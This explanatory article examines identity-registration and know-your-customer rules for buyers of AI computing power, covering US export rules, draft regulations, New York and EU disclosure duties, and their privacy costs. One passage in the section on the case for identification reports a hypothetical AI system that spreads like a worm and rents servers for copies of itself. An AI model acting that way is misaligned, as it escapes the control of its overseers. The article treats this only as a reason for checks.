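# Identity registration for buyers of AI computing power: the case for it, and its privacy and safety costs

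## What identity registration means and whom it identifies

In AI, identity registration is a rule requiring anyone who buys a large amount of computing power to reveal who they are to the seller, a government office or the public. Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity developers use to train and run AI models, usually supplied by specialised chips in data centres. The most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips or more, which few organisations can afford. A regulator who wants to know who is building such models can therefore start with the sellers of compute, who are also few and already have their customers' names on invoices.

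Governments have adopted some identity registration rules, and researchers have proposed many more. People who argue about them often have different schemes in mind. One scheme keeps a company's name in a cloud provider's files, while another puts the home address of the company's owner into a government database.

### How rules measure compute

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. A cloud provider can estimate this total without looking at a customer's data, because providers bill by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into total FLOP (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*).

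US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a chip's capacity rather than how much computing anyone has done with it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (in trillions per second) times the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,832, which at 16-bit precision is roughly 990 trillion operations per second. A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. Running at peak speed for a year, those chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

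### How buyers get compute, and who learns their names

A company can buy AI chips from the designer, from a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, or from a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a market in which a few large distributors supply a scattered network of small resellers, which deal with the final buyers. Nvidia knows the names of companies that buy from it directly, but when chips pass through a distributor, the reseller may be the only firm that has dealt with the buyer. Under US law, the original seller is liable for what happens after a resale only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, though it is not allowed to deliberately ignore warning signs.

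Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically with the US government. Export-control officials, customs officers and the Census Bureau can read these filings, but the public cannot. The filings are accurate only if the people who complete them are honest. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip smuggling, reports that US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business in October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false end-user documents.

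Many developers rent computing power instead. The service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a draft U.S. regulation for cloud providers, defines IaaS in essentially this way and covers free trials. It does not cover chatbot subscriptions, where the customer uses a model that the seller has already set up. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, treats identity checks on the users of finished models as a separate idea with its own privacy problems.

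Cloud providers typically collect customer data such as names, phone numbers, tax identifiers, bank and card details, internet addresses and government identity documents, according to a review of large and small providers' privacy policies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Customers can falsify much of this, but they can hardly falsify the billing record of which hardware they used and for how long. Providers can also keep checking their customers and cut them off, whereas a chip seller's control over who uses the product ends at the first sale, as Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*.

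Resale also weakens that advantage. A reseller can open a cloud account and sell the capacity on in slices, so the provider may know the reseller but not its customers. The Commerce draft would have made US providers ensure that their foreign resellers ran identity checks. The November 2026 rule addresses the same gap by requiring chip suppliers to ask foreign data centres how they screen their customers and who owns those customers.

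Some of the largest developers run their own data centres. Their chip supplier knows who they are, but no outside firm rents them computing time or keeps a record of how they use it. Heim and colleagues would treat such companies as compute providers, so that none could avoid the rules by calling its usage internal.

### Four duties that the word "registration" covers

**The identity check.** Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they establish who a client is before the bank serves them. Stricter versions also ask who owns the client and what it will do with the service. A check creates a record but does not by itself involve sharing that record with anyone. The Commerce draft asked providers to reach a "reasonable belief" that they knew each foreign customer's true identity. For a company, this means identifying its beneficial owners, which the draft defined as anyone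 who exercises substantial control over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Chip exporters can run similar checks. Avellar and Grunewald describe software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies, and rate it as useful for screening before a sale but no help in monitoring what happens afterwards.

A reporting duty requires providers to send information to the government without being asked. Heim and colleagues distinguish this from record-keeping. In many cases, they would have providers keep the data and hand it over in response to a warrant or other existing legal authority. They would reserve routine reports for cases such as very large training runs. Egan and Heim would have providers report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, so most customers' names would never leave the provider. Their suggested signs of high risk include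 being on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

A compute registry is a central record, usually held by a government, of who owns or uses large amounts of compute. It covers everyone in scope, whether or not they are under suspicion. Most proposals would register chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential proposal, describes a directory that links each chip's unique number to its owner and is updated whenever the chip changes hands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the chip's location and a second register for data centres, perhaps those drawing more than one megawatt, the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry that also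 records when owners take chips out of service. All of these proposals identify the owner of the hardware. A company that rents chips would not appear unless lawmakers also required a register of customers.

Where the law requires a licence, an official must approve the sale before it can go ahead, and the buyer's identity data is one of the things the official considers. Checking, reporting and registration rules don't require this approval, so the seller can complete the sale once it has followed them.

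One law can impose several of these duties at once, which helps to explain the confusion. According to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will give companies from China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The same rule makes suppliers gather information about the data centre's customers, and it contains a reporting duty. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients headquartered in the United States can avoid this by reporting every month.

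### Who keeps the file, and who can read it

Tarn Biologics, an invented company, rents 1,000 H100s from a cloud provider for six months to train a protein model. Its founder owns 55 percent of the company, a retired investor owns 35 percent through a wholly owned holding company, and an early employee owns the remaining 10 percent. By the 25 percent test, the founder and the investor are beneficial owners and the employee is not. The cloud account lists the name and phone number of the Tarn engineer who opened it.

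The provider has all of this whatever the law says about custody. The difference lies in who else can see it.

| Who is looking | Provider-held record | Confidential registry | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider | The whole file | The whole file | The whole file |
| The regulator | Nothing, unless it uses legal process or a reporting duty applies | Tarn's entry, at any time | Tarn's entry, at any time |
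| A competitor, a journalist or a stranger | Nothing, unless the file leaks | Nothing, unless the registry leaks | Whatever the register prints |

When the provider holds the record, investigators need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get it, and they need to know which provider to ask. The Commerce draft followed this model. Providers would have kept customer files for at least two years after an account closed and protected them, through safeguards such as encryption, from employees who had no need to see them.

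A confidential registry keeps buyers' records in one place, so investigators don't have to search for them. If Tarn had split its order among three providers, each would have seen a customer with about 330 chips, and only someone with all three records could have added them up. But keeping the records together also means that one theft or one careless official could expose every buyer in the country.

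Tarn's competitors could learn from a public register that a protein company had just taken on 1,000 H100s, and guess at its plans. Outsiders could also use the register to check what the company and the regulator say. The register would not have to reveal where the investor lives, because it could list only the company's name and the size of the order. Who can read a record and how much detail it contains are separate choices, so a public list of company names reveals less about individuals than a provider's folder of passport scans reveals to one dishonest employee.

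### The people in the file

Under Egan and Heim's suggested requirements, identifying a company also means identifying the people who own and run it. For the company, they list its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, along with its directors, senior managers and board members. For each beneficial owner and each of the "key personnel", they list full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. The Commerce draft's minimum list was shorter. It left out date of birth and accepted a business address in place of a home address.

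Heim and colleagues observe that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects individuals and usually places fewer limits on data about companies. They expect this to make oversight of the largest AI projects simpler, since a small number of corporations run them. This reasoning holds for Tarn's name and the size of its order, but it applies much less to Tarn's investor, whose home address is personal data regardless of which company the investor owns.

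Some buyers are individuals. The Commerce draft defined a customer as any individual or entity with an account, so a foreign student renting a single server would have gone through the same check as a corporation. Designers of chip registries have tended to leave individuals out. The chip-owner directory in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* could exempt them as long as they buy only a small share of data-centre chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the option of tracking only chips, or quantities of chips, for which individuals' privacy is less of a concern.

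Contact persons get less attention. Tarn's engineer neither owns nor controls the company and is in the file only because they opened the account. The Commerce draft called for recording the internet address, date and time whenever someone accessed or administered a foreign customer's account. For a small company with one administrator, those records would amount to a log of one employee's working hours.

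The names of staff connected with an incident come up when the company has to report that a model caused harm or a safeguard failed, not when it buys compute. Heim and colleagues count attribution after an incident among the purposes of record-keeping, but tracing a model to the company that trained it does not require the name of anyone who worked on it. Whether a report should name those staff is a question about accountability inside the company.

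A good reason for a regulator to know that Tarn rented 1,000 chips may not justify recording the home address of Tarn's investor, let alone publishing the engineer's name. Whether each identification is justified depends on what knowing the name allows someone to do, whether a company name or a sealed file would have served as well, and what happens to the person named.

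## What current rules and past proposals require buyers to disclose

Since January 2024, officials in Washington and legislators in California have drafted three measures that would have identified buyers of compute, none of which seems to have taken effect. The rules that did become law cover only companies with ties to China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and the few developers that train the largest models. These rules don't cover an American company that rents 1,000 chips in an American data centre.

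| Measure | Who holds the identity data | Who else may see it | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal for cloud providers, January 2024 | The provider or its foreign reseller | Commerce, for foreign customers training certain models; investigators with legal process | Civil fines; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | Apparently never finalised |
| US proposal on large clusters, September 2024 | Commerce | Closed to the public | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Apparently never finalised |
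| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The data-centre operator | The state attorney general, on request | Up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones | Vetoed |
| US chip rule, January 2026 | The exporter and Commerce | Other US agencies that review the licence | Civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal, or a fixed sum if that is higher; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | In force |
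| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | The foreign data centre, with evidence of its checks going to the chip supplier | Commerce | As for the January rule | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| New York's section 1428 | A state office | The public sees a list of developers | $1,000 a day | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act's notification duty | The European Commission | The public sees a list of models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |

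### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), began as a measure against hackers. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs US export controls. The bureau says foreign attackers rented American servers, used them for theft or spying, and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers, who may not have known who their customers were. In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 extended the checks to resellers' customers and added a duty to report foreigners who train powerful models.

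Each provider would have written its own customer identification programme (CIP), subject to minimum requirements. It would have had to record each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses used to access or administer the account. Commerce left out national identity numbers after public comments persuaded it that checking them would be burdensome and unnecessary.

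Providers would have had to verify the identities only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They would still have had to collect basic information from everyone, since a provider can't tell that an applicant is American without asking. Commerce invited comments on whether providers should delete the data on accounts that only Americans owned and could use.

The draft applied to purchases of any size. Its definition of IaaS covered content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic. Most customers of these services have nothing to do with AI. The breadth makes sense for a rule against hackers, who can do a lot of damage from one cheap server, but it would have been poorly suited to finding the developers of large models.

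A provider could have checked identities with documents, other evidence, or both. Its programme would have had to set out whether, after a failed check, the provider would refuse the account, allow access under extra monitoring while it kept trying, or close the account later. It would also have had to offer a remedy to legitimate customers who failed the check and to people whose stolen details had been used to open an account. Once a year, the provider would have certified to Commerce that its programme was up to date and stated how often it had been unable to verify a foreign customer. If it learned that a foreign reseller was not running checks, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

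Under this part of the draft, providers would have kept their customer files, and Commerce would routinely have seen only the written programme and the failure count.

The draft's section on AI training would have required a provider to notify Commerce of a training run and send the customer's basic file if it knew that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid this duty by ignoring strong signs of such use. The draft gave no FLOP figure for these models. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and revise them as the technology changed.

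Commerce would also have gained the power to ban or restrict accounts for a named foreign person, or for people in a country from which many attackers rented US servers. Such a ban depends on the identity checks, because a provider can't block someone it hasn't identified. A provider that showed it followed good security practice might have been exempted from the checks.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn the draft rule since then. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, including its instruction to require training reports and reseller checks. The 2021 order remains in force, so Commerce could still finalise identity checks on providers' direct foreign customers without a new law, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

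### Large clusters and California's customer checks

In September 2024 the same bureau proposed that any US company or individual file a report if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster is a group of machines with links fast enough for them to work as one computer. The cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

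Companies would have reported every quarter on their training plans, who owned and held their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how they protected the weights from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. Most of them would have been well known in the industry, so the sensitive information in a report was the company's activities rather than its identity. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the proposal, restricts publication of information that companies supply in confidence.

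This proposal also carried out an instruction in the 2023 order, and it too seems to have gone no further after the revocation.

California came closer to a law when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in August 2024. The bill would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to identify a customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and repeat these checks before each further use on that scale.

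The clause would have applied to both American and foreign customers. Operators would have had to keep customer records for seven years, compared with two years in the Commerce draft, and record the internet address, date and time of each access to a customer's resources. The state attorney general could have asked for these records. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down everything a customer was running, a requirement that the federal drafts did not include.

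Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed a year later, places duties on developers but does not require customer checks.

### The US chip rules of 2026

By 2026 the federal government had moved from cloud regulation to export control. A company that wants an export licence, or wants to show it doesn't need one, must now provide information about other companies' customers.

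The first of the two rules made it easier to sell chips to China. Until 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence for chips of the Nvidia H200's class. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a review of each application on its merits, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. Most of these concern supply and testing. For example, an exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States.

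Two conditions concern identity. The recipient must run rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must describe those checks in its application. The exporter must also give the bureau a list of remote users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. For a data centre in China that rents out its chips, the list could include nearly all its customers. The rule's preamble gives no minimum customer size for inclusion on the list.

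The list goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security and the other agencies that review the application. Under the bureau's filing rules, information from licence applications stays closed to the public unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security approves its release. The list covers only the customers of companies that apply for American chips. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year.

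The second rule covers renting. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The rule aims to prevent such arrangements from getting round the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it already binds companies, but the bureau is taking comments and may revise it.

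The rule's licence requirement has a threshold of 12 million TPP and covers access by companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. Separate data centres count as one if they share work over a network. Law firms describe the total slightly differently. In Katten's summary, the 12 million applies to a single company from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster's wording refers to companies in the plural. The difference matters to a data centre with two unrelated Chinese customers who rent 400 H100s each, because they exceed the threshold only when counted together.

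Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the data centre's customer checks to cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier must be able to produce information about those checks.

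Suppose a Japanese data centre orders 2,000 H100s from an American server maker, and one of its existing customers is Tarn Biologics, the invented company that rents 1,000 H100s. The server maker asks how the centre screens its customers. The centre has to find out who owns Tarn, including who owns the holding company with the 35 percent stake. Tarn has no connection with China, but the centre can't know that without checking, so it has to check every customer.

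If the data centre refuses to answer, that is a warning sign for the server maker. Unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping, the bureau will presume that it knew of a forbidden use, and shipping without a licence would then be a violation. Jones Day notes that being unable to provide the information has the same effect as refusing, so a data centre with careless records is in the same position as one hiding a Chinese customer. The bureau does not have to demand names itself, because suppliers have a strong reason to ask for them.

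It is unclear how much personal information companies will share as a result. The regulation, as the National Law Review quotes it, calls for "sufficient information" about the data centre's checks. A centre might satisfy a supplier with a signed description of its procedures and a statement that no customer has restricted owners. A more cautious supplier might insist on seeing the customer list, which would put details of Tarn's ownership in the files of a company Tarn has never dealt with. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years.

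Suppose Tarn's retired investor lives in Hong Kong, which counts as China for US export controls. The investor owns 35 percent of Tarn, which has an American headquarters and no Chinese parent. Tarn is not a restricted customer under the bureau's description of the licence requirement, although the screening would still identify the investor. Jones Day reads the requirement more broadly, as covering companies that people in restricted countries own or control. Until the bureau clarifies the point, a cautious data centre operator will probably record such owners and ask a lawyer.

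According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply AI models for a company in a restricted country. The data centre may therefore need to know who its customers' customers are.

The duties continue after the sale. The supplier must warn the recipient that a later change to a forbidden use will need the bureau's approval, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years after the sale, the centre itself must apply for a licence. Centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those that continue without a licence face future export restrictions, and the bureau has warned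 that it may add foreign evaders to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to ship to.

Two exclusions narrow the rule. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products for an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to the bureau. On the National Law Review's reading, it also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a US data centre, because those chips have never left the country. The United States therefore now requires more scrutiny of a Chinese company renting American chips in Tokyo than of one renting them in Virginia. The 2024 draft would have covered the customer in Virginia.

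For American recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, monthly reports replace a licence. According to the National Law Review, the reports must name the parties to each deal, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and give the destination, product, total processing performance (TPP), quantity and date. These are company names, and the rule as the law firms summarise it doesn't require the reports to name individual owners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries that need a licence, with an exception for preapproved companies. This probably results from the older country-based requirements, which Morrison Foerster says the rule restored.

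The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had long advised companies that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because nothing is shipped to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court could conclude that the bureau has taken a power Congress did not grant.

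The bureau argues that part of the ban already existed, because its export rules required a licence when a company from a restricted country was the only remote user of a data centre's chips or used more than half of the computing capacity. It advises companies that broke this requirement to come forward. That would presumably mean telling the US government about past customers who believed their rentals were legal.

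### New York's disclosure statement

New York's law requires large AI developers to identify themselves, wherever they get their chips. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A frontier developer is one that has used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Developers file the statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay the office's running costs.

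Section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a developer to file a statement listing every name under which it does business, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, its owners, and the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact who can answer the government's questions. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

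The ownership rules differ for private and listed companies. A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did at any time in the past five years. If Tarn were large enough to file, it would have to list all three of its owners, including the early employee with 10 percent, whom the Commerce draft's 25 percent test would have left out.

When the developer or its ultimate parent is a listed company, the developer has to name only owners of 50 percent or more. Few listed companies have such an owner, so these developers will often have nobody to name. US securities law partly fills this gap by requiring most investors with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes in public filings. Owners of private companies face no equivalent requirement, so New York will be collecting names that may not be in any other government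 file.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, and the law forbids it to include the contact details of the three named people. The law does not explicitly forbid it to include the developers' owners, though a "list of large frontier developers" would most naturally contain only company names. People could also request the statements under the state's freedom of information law, which has exemptions for personal privacy and trade secrets. Nobody has yet tested how those exemptions apply to a private AI company's shareholders.

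The law also lets the office set the form of the filing. Section 1428 does not require an owner's home address, date of birth or identity document, but the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so how much personal detail the state holds will depend on the office's registration forms.

A developer that fails to file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any fees it owes. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The fine alone would probably not persuade a developer to disclose an investor's name it wanted to keep secret. The ban on operating in New York without a current statement might, although section 1428 itself provides only these penalties for violating the ban.

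The three contacts have a narrow job, which is to receive official questions about the law. Reports of safety incidents fall under other provisions.

### The EU's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure from the company that develops a model and offers it in Europe, wherever the company trained it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so it may have to give notice before training ends.

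The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may also argue in it that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The article on notification doesn't require the developer to disclose who owns it. Separately, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to deal with the authorities. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. From this list, the public learns that a model exists and who made it, and can infer that its training used a lot of computing power.

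The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A cloud provider whose customer trains such a model does not have to report anything. If the customer does not report the model, the Commission can still designate it, but must first find out that it exists.

### Which buyers the thresholds catch

The US remote-access rule measures capacity in total processing performance (TPP), while New York and the EU count the total FLOP that went into a model. Comparing them requires assumptions about how long the chips run and what fraction of their peak performance they reach.

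Chips totaling 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s, have a combined peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a common choice for training. This is their TPP divided by 16, in trillions of operations per second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they would perform 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP at that speed.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a large run:

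7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 8 percent of the EU's threshold and 0.8 percent of New York's. The same chips would have to run for 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and for more than ten years to reach 10^26. Reaching 10^26 in one month would take about 97,000 H100s. Training at 8-bit precision would roughly double the chips' output, but the total would still be far below both thresholds.

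The gap reflects the governments' different aims. The US rule is meant to limit what Chinese companies can do with American chips, including running finished models, and a few hundred chips are enough for much of that. New York and the EU want to know who is building the most powerful models. The November rule replaced the January 2025 export framework, which no one ever enforced. That framework allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure.

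Tarn's 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP. Over its six-month rental, at 40 percent utilisation, they perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Tarn is well over the US line and under both of the others, and what it must disclose depends almost entirely on where it is and where it rents:

| Tarn's headquarters | Where it rents | What happens under the rules in force | What the 2024 cloud draft would have added |
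|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | No identification to any of these governments | The provider collects the basic file without verifying it |
| United States | Japan | The data centre checks who owns Tarn | Nothing, if the data centre is Japanese-owned |
| Canada | United States | No identification to any of these governments | The provider verifies Tarn, its founder and its investor |
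| China | Japan | The data centre's chip supplier, or the centre itself, needs a US licence | Nothing, if the data centre is Japanese-owned |
| China | United States | Outside the text of the November rule | The provider verifies Tarn, its founder and its investor |

The US threshold measures the capacity a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A Chinese company with access to 1,000 H100s in Japan for a single weekend would exceed it. An American company running the same chips in the US would take eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Even then, New York would require it to disclose its owners' names only if it had used all of that compute on one model and had more than $500 million in revenue.

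## The case for mandatory identification

Supporters of mandatory identification argue that a regulator can't oversee a developer it doesn't know about. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a law requiring safety measures during the training of powerful models. If a company ignores the law, the authorities can penalise it only if they find out.

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development for governments to monitor. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff, but data and algorithms are easy to copy, and civil liberties limit how closely a government may watch people. The chips and power supply for a large training run are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count them. The chips also come from very few suppliers. In 2024, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics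 processors, the usual AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

If a government waits to regulate models until they are in use, it may be unable to find them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the hardware needed to train a leading model at 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while a few chips are enough to run a copy. Anyone who steals the model, or downloads it after an open release, can run it almost anywhere. During training, the few sellers involved can hardly avoid knowing that a large project is under way.

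A register would mainly help regulators identify unexpected customers, such as a new company with unexplained funding or a front for a foreign army. It would add little to what they know about the best-known developers. *Computing Power* notes that public information usually gives a rough idea of who has a lot of compute.

Export controls provide a second argument. When Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to check whether they were renting chips to Chinese companies that were barred from buying them. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they expected American providers to lose business and Chinese customers to move to suppliers outside US control. They wanted providers to identify large customers and refuse any on the Entity List that lacked a licence. Providers would also have to check who owns these customers, since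 a listed company can rent through a subsidiary.

The third argument is that someone must be reachable when things go wrong. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, investigators could consult the provider's records, and the government could order the provider to cut a customer off. This argument supports keeping a company name and a reachable contact on record, but not much more.

Egan and Heim also consider the possibility that a customer is software. An AI system that spread like a computer worm might try to rent servers for copies of itself, and a provider could stop it by requiring a real legal entity behind each account. But a copy may need only a few chips, so checks that begin at the scale of a large training run would miss it. To prevent this, providers would have to check small customers too.

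### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim suggested setting the scheme's threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times what Tarn's 1,000 H100s perform in six months. Tarn's founder and investor would therefore not be registered.

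Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who crossed it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few customers to cross it unexpectedly. A customer who wants thousands of linked chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team, and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. However, developers may rent two to four times as much compute as the final training run uses, because they experiment first. A provider counting chip-hours would therefore identify some customers whose final training runs used less than the threshold.

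The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It would have reason to lower the threshold if training became more efficient, and to raise it if defences against misuse improved.

Above the threshold, the provider would check the company, its owners and its key staff against government registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expect the information to be easy to get, because companies already give it to their banks. The provider would also ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. Afterwards it would watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it would run a finished model.

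Providers would record each decision to supply or refuse compute above the threshold, and would report only customers who matched a high-risk profile. They would also need to share customer information with each other, since a customer could split an order among several providers. US competition law may restrict such sharing, so Egan and Heim ask for official guidance. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

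A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme. Egan and Heim want it to impose serious fines, citing the experience of US banks. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

The last step is diplomacy, because if only American providers ran these checks, customers who cared about privacy might move to countries with lighter rules. Egan and Heim want the United States to seek matching rules abroad, starting with countries that host many data centres. In the longer run, they want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

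Egan and Heim concede that a provider can't reliably confirm what a customer says about its purpose, and that some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is running. They accept this because they expect more intrusive checks to provoke a backlash and weaken the US industry. The scheme would instead rely on outward signs, such as how many chips a customer uses, how long it uses them and how they are connected. They also concede that it would miss dangerous models that need little compute, including some that already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They think a threshold low enough to catch those models would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

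Egan and Heim mostly use "privacy" to mean the confidentiality of a customer's code and data. They say much less about the privacy of directors and owners, whose birth dates and home addresses providers would keep on file. They argue in detail for knowing which companies use the most compute, but their main reason for collecting these personal details is that banks do it.

### Microsoft's licences and the chip registries

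Five months earlier, Microsoft had proposed customer checks in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). The checks were part of a licensing system for developers of "highly capable" models and for the data centres where those models are tested or deployed. Developers would have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centres. For sensitive uses, data centre operators would have to know the customers accessing the model. Microsoft also suggested that operators report compute use that looks like a large training run, so that a regulator could investigate.

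The duty to know a model's users could cover much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's scheme would, because using a finished model costs very little. Microsoft did not specify which uses would count as sensitive, who would keep the data, or a compute threshold. It called compute an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last, and hoped to replace it soon with a test of what models can do. Microsoft's support is only weak evidence that the burden would be light, since a company of its size can afford a licence more easily than a small competitor can.

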